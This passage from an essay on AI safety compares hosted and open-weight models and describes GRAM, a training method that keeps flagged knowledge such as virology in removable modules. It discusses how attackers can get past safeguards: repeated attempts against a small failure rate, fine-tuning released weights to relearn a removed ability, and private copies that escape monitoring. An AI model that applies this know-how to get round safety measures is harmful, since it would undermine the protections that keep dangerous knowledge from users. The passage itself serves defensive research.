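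| Faults found later | The operator can withdraw the model | Copies stay in circulation |

Xhonneux and colleagues exclude released weights from their method's scope for the reason given in the second row, that a harmful answer is just as usable with a flag on it. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic said, for similar reasons, that open-weights models may carry more risk, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can recall the weights after release. The comparison matters more as open models improve. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the alarm in Silicon Valley when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the leading American ones.

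Dearnaley's third premise can hold for a hosted model, although a theft of the weights would end it overnight. It fails for released weights.

### Changing behaviour and withholding knowledge

Tags are better suited to changing behaviour than to withholding knowledge. If a hosted assistant insults one user in a thousand, tagging has largely worked, and filtering might not have done much better. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for weapon-making instructions, because a user needs to get them only once. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a user who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting them.

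Hosting a model helps keep dangerous knowledge from users, because the operator can notice someone who asks a thousand times, but it doesn't help a human-blind design, which also has to keep information from the system itself.

### Knowledge in detachable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., July 2026) introduced Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method that trains on flagged text but keeps most of what the model learns from it in removable modules. Each flagged subject gets a small module in every layer of the network. Text on that subject always updates its module but updates the shared weights only some of the time, so specialist knowledge collects in the module. An operator could then turn on virology for a vetted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. In a model with 800 million parameters, turning modules off reduced ability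 in virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language about as much as filtering out the flagged text did. GRAM took one training run instead of the five that filtering would have needed.

Turning a module off is only selection, because the weights are still on the server and turning it on again restores the ability. Deleting the module from a copy before releasing it comes close to removal. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens of flagged text, and the model without its modules resisted relearning the ability about as well as filtered models did. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method applied after training. An attacker with more data would recover more of the ability, as they would from a filtered model.

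GRAM also handles missing labels better than filtering does. When only half of the training data had labels, the model without its modules predicted flagged text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model predicted it as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues think unlabelled text on a subject mostly changes the module that already specialises in that subject. The largest model they tested had 5 billion parameters, and they do not know whether the separation survives post-training. They call the work preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not used it in its production models.

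In an online discussion of the method, a reader asked whether removal still matters once models can infer missing knowledge or learn it from a prompt. The reply was that Roland and colleagues' approach would still force an attacker to supply a lot of material, which the developer of a closed model could notice. Nobody can monitor for this when the attacker runs a private copy of released weights.

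Overlap is the harder problem for human-blind designs. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may cleanly separate a flagged ability from wanted ones that depend on much of the same knowledge. Most web text has little to do with advanced virology, but almost any clean text teaches a model about people, so deleting a module for text about humans would leave that knowledge in the shared weights.
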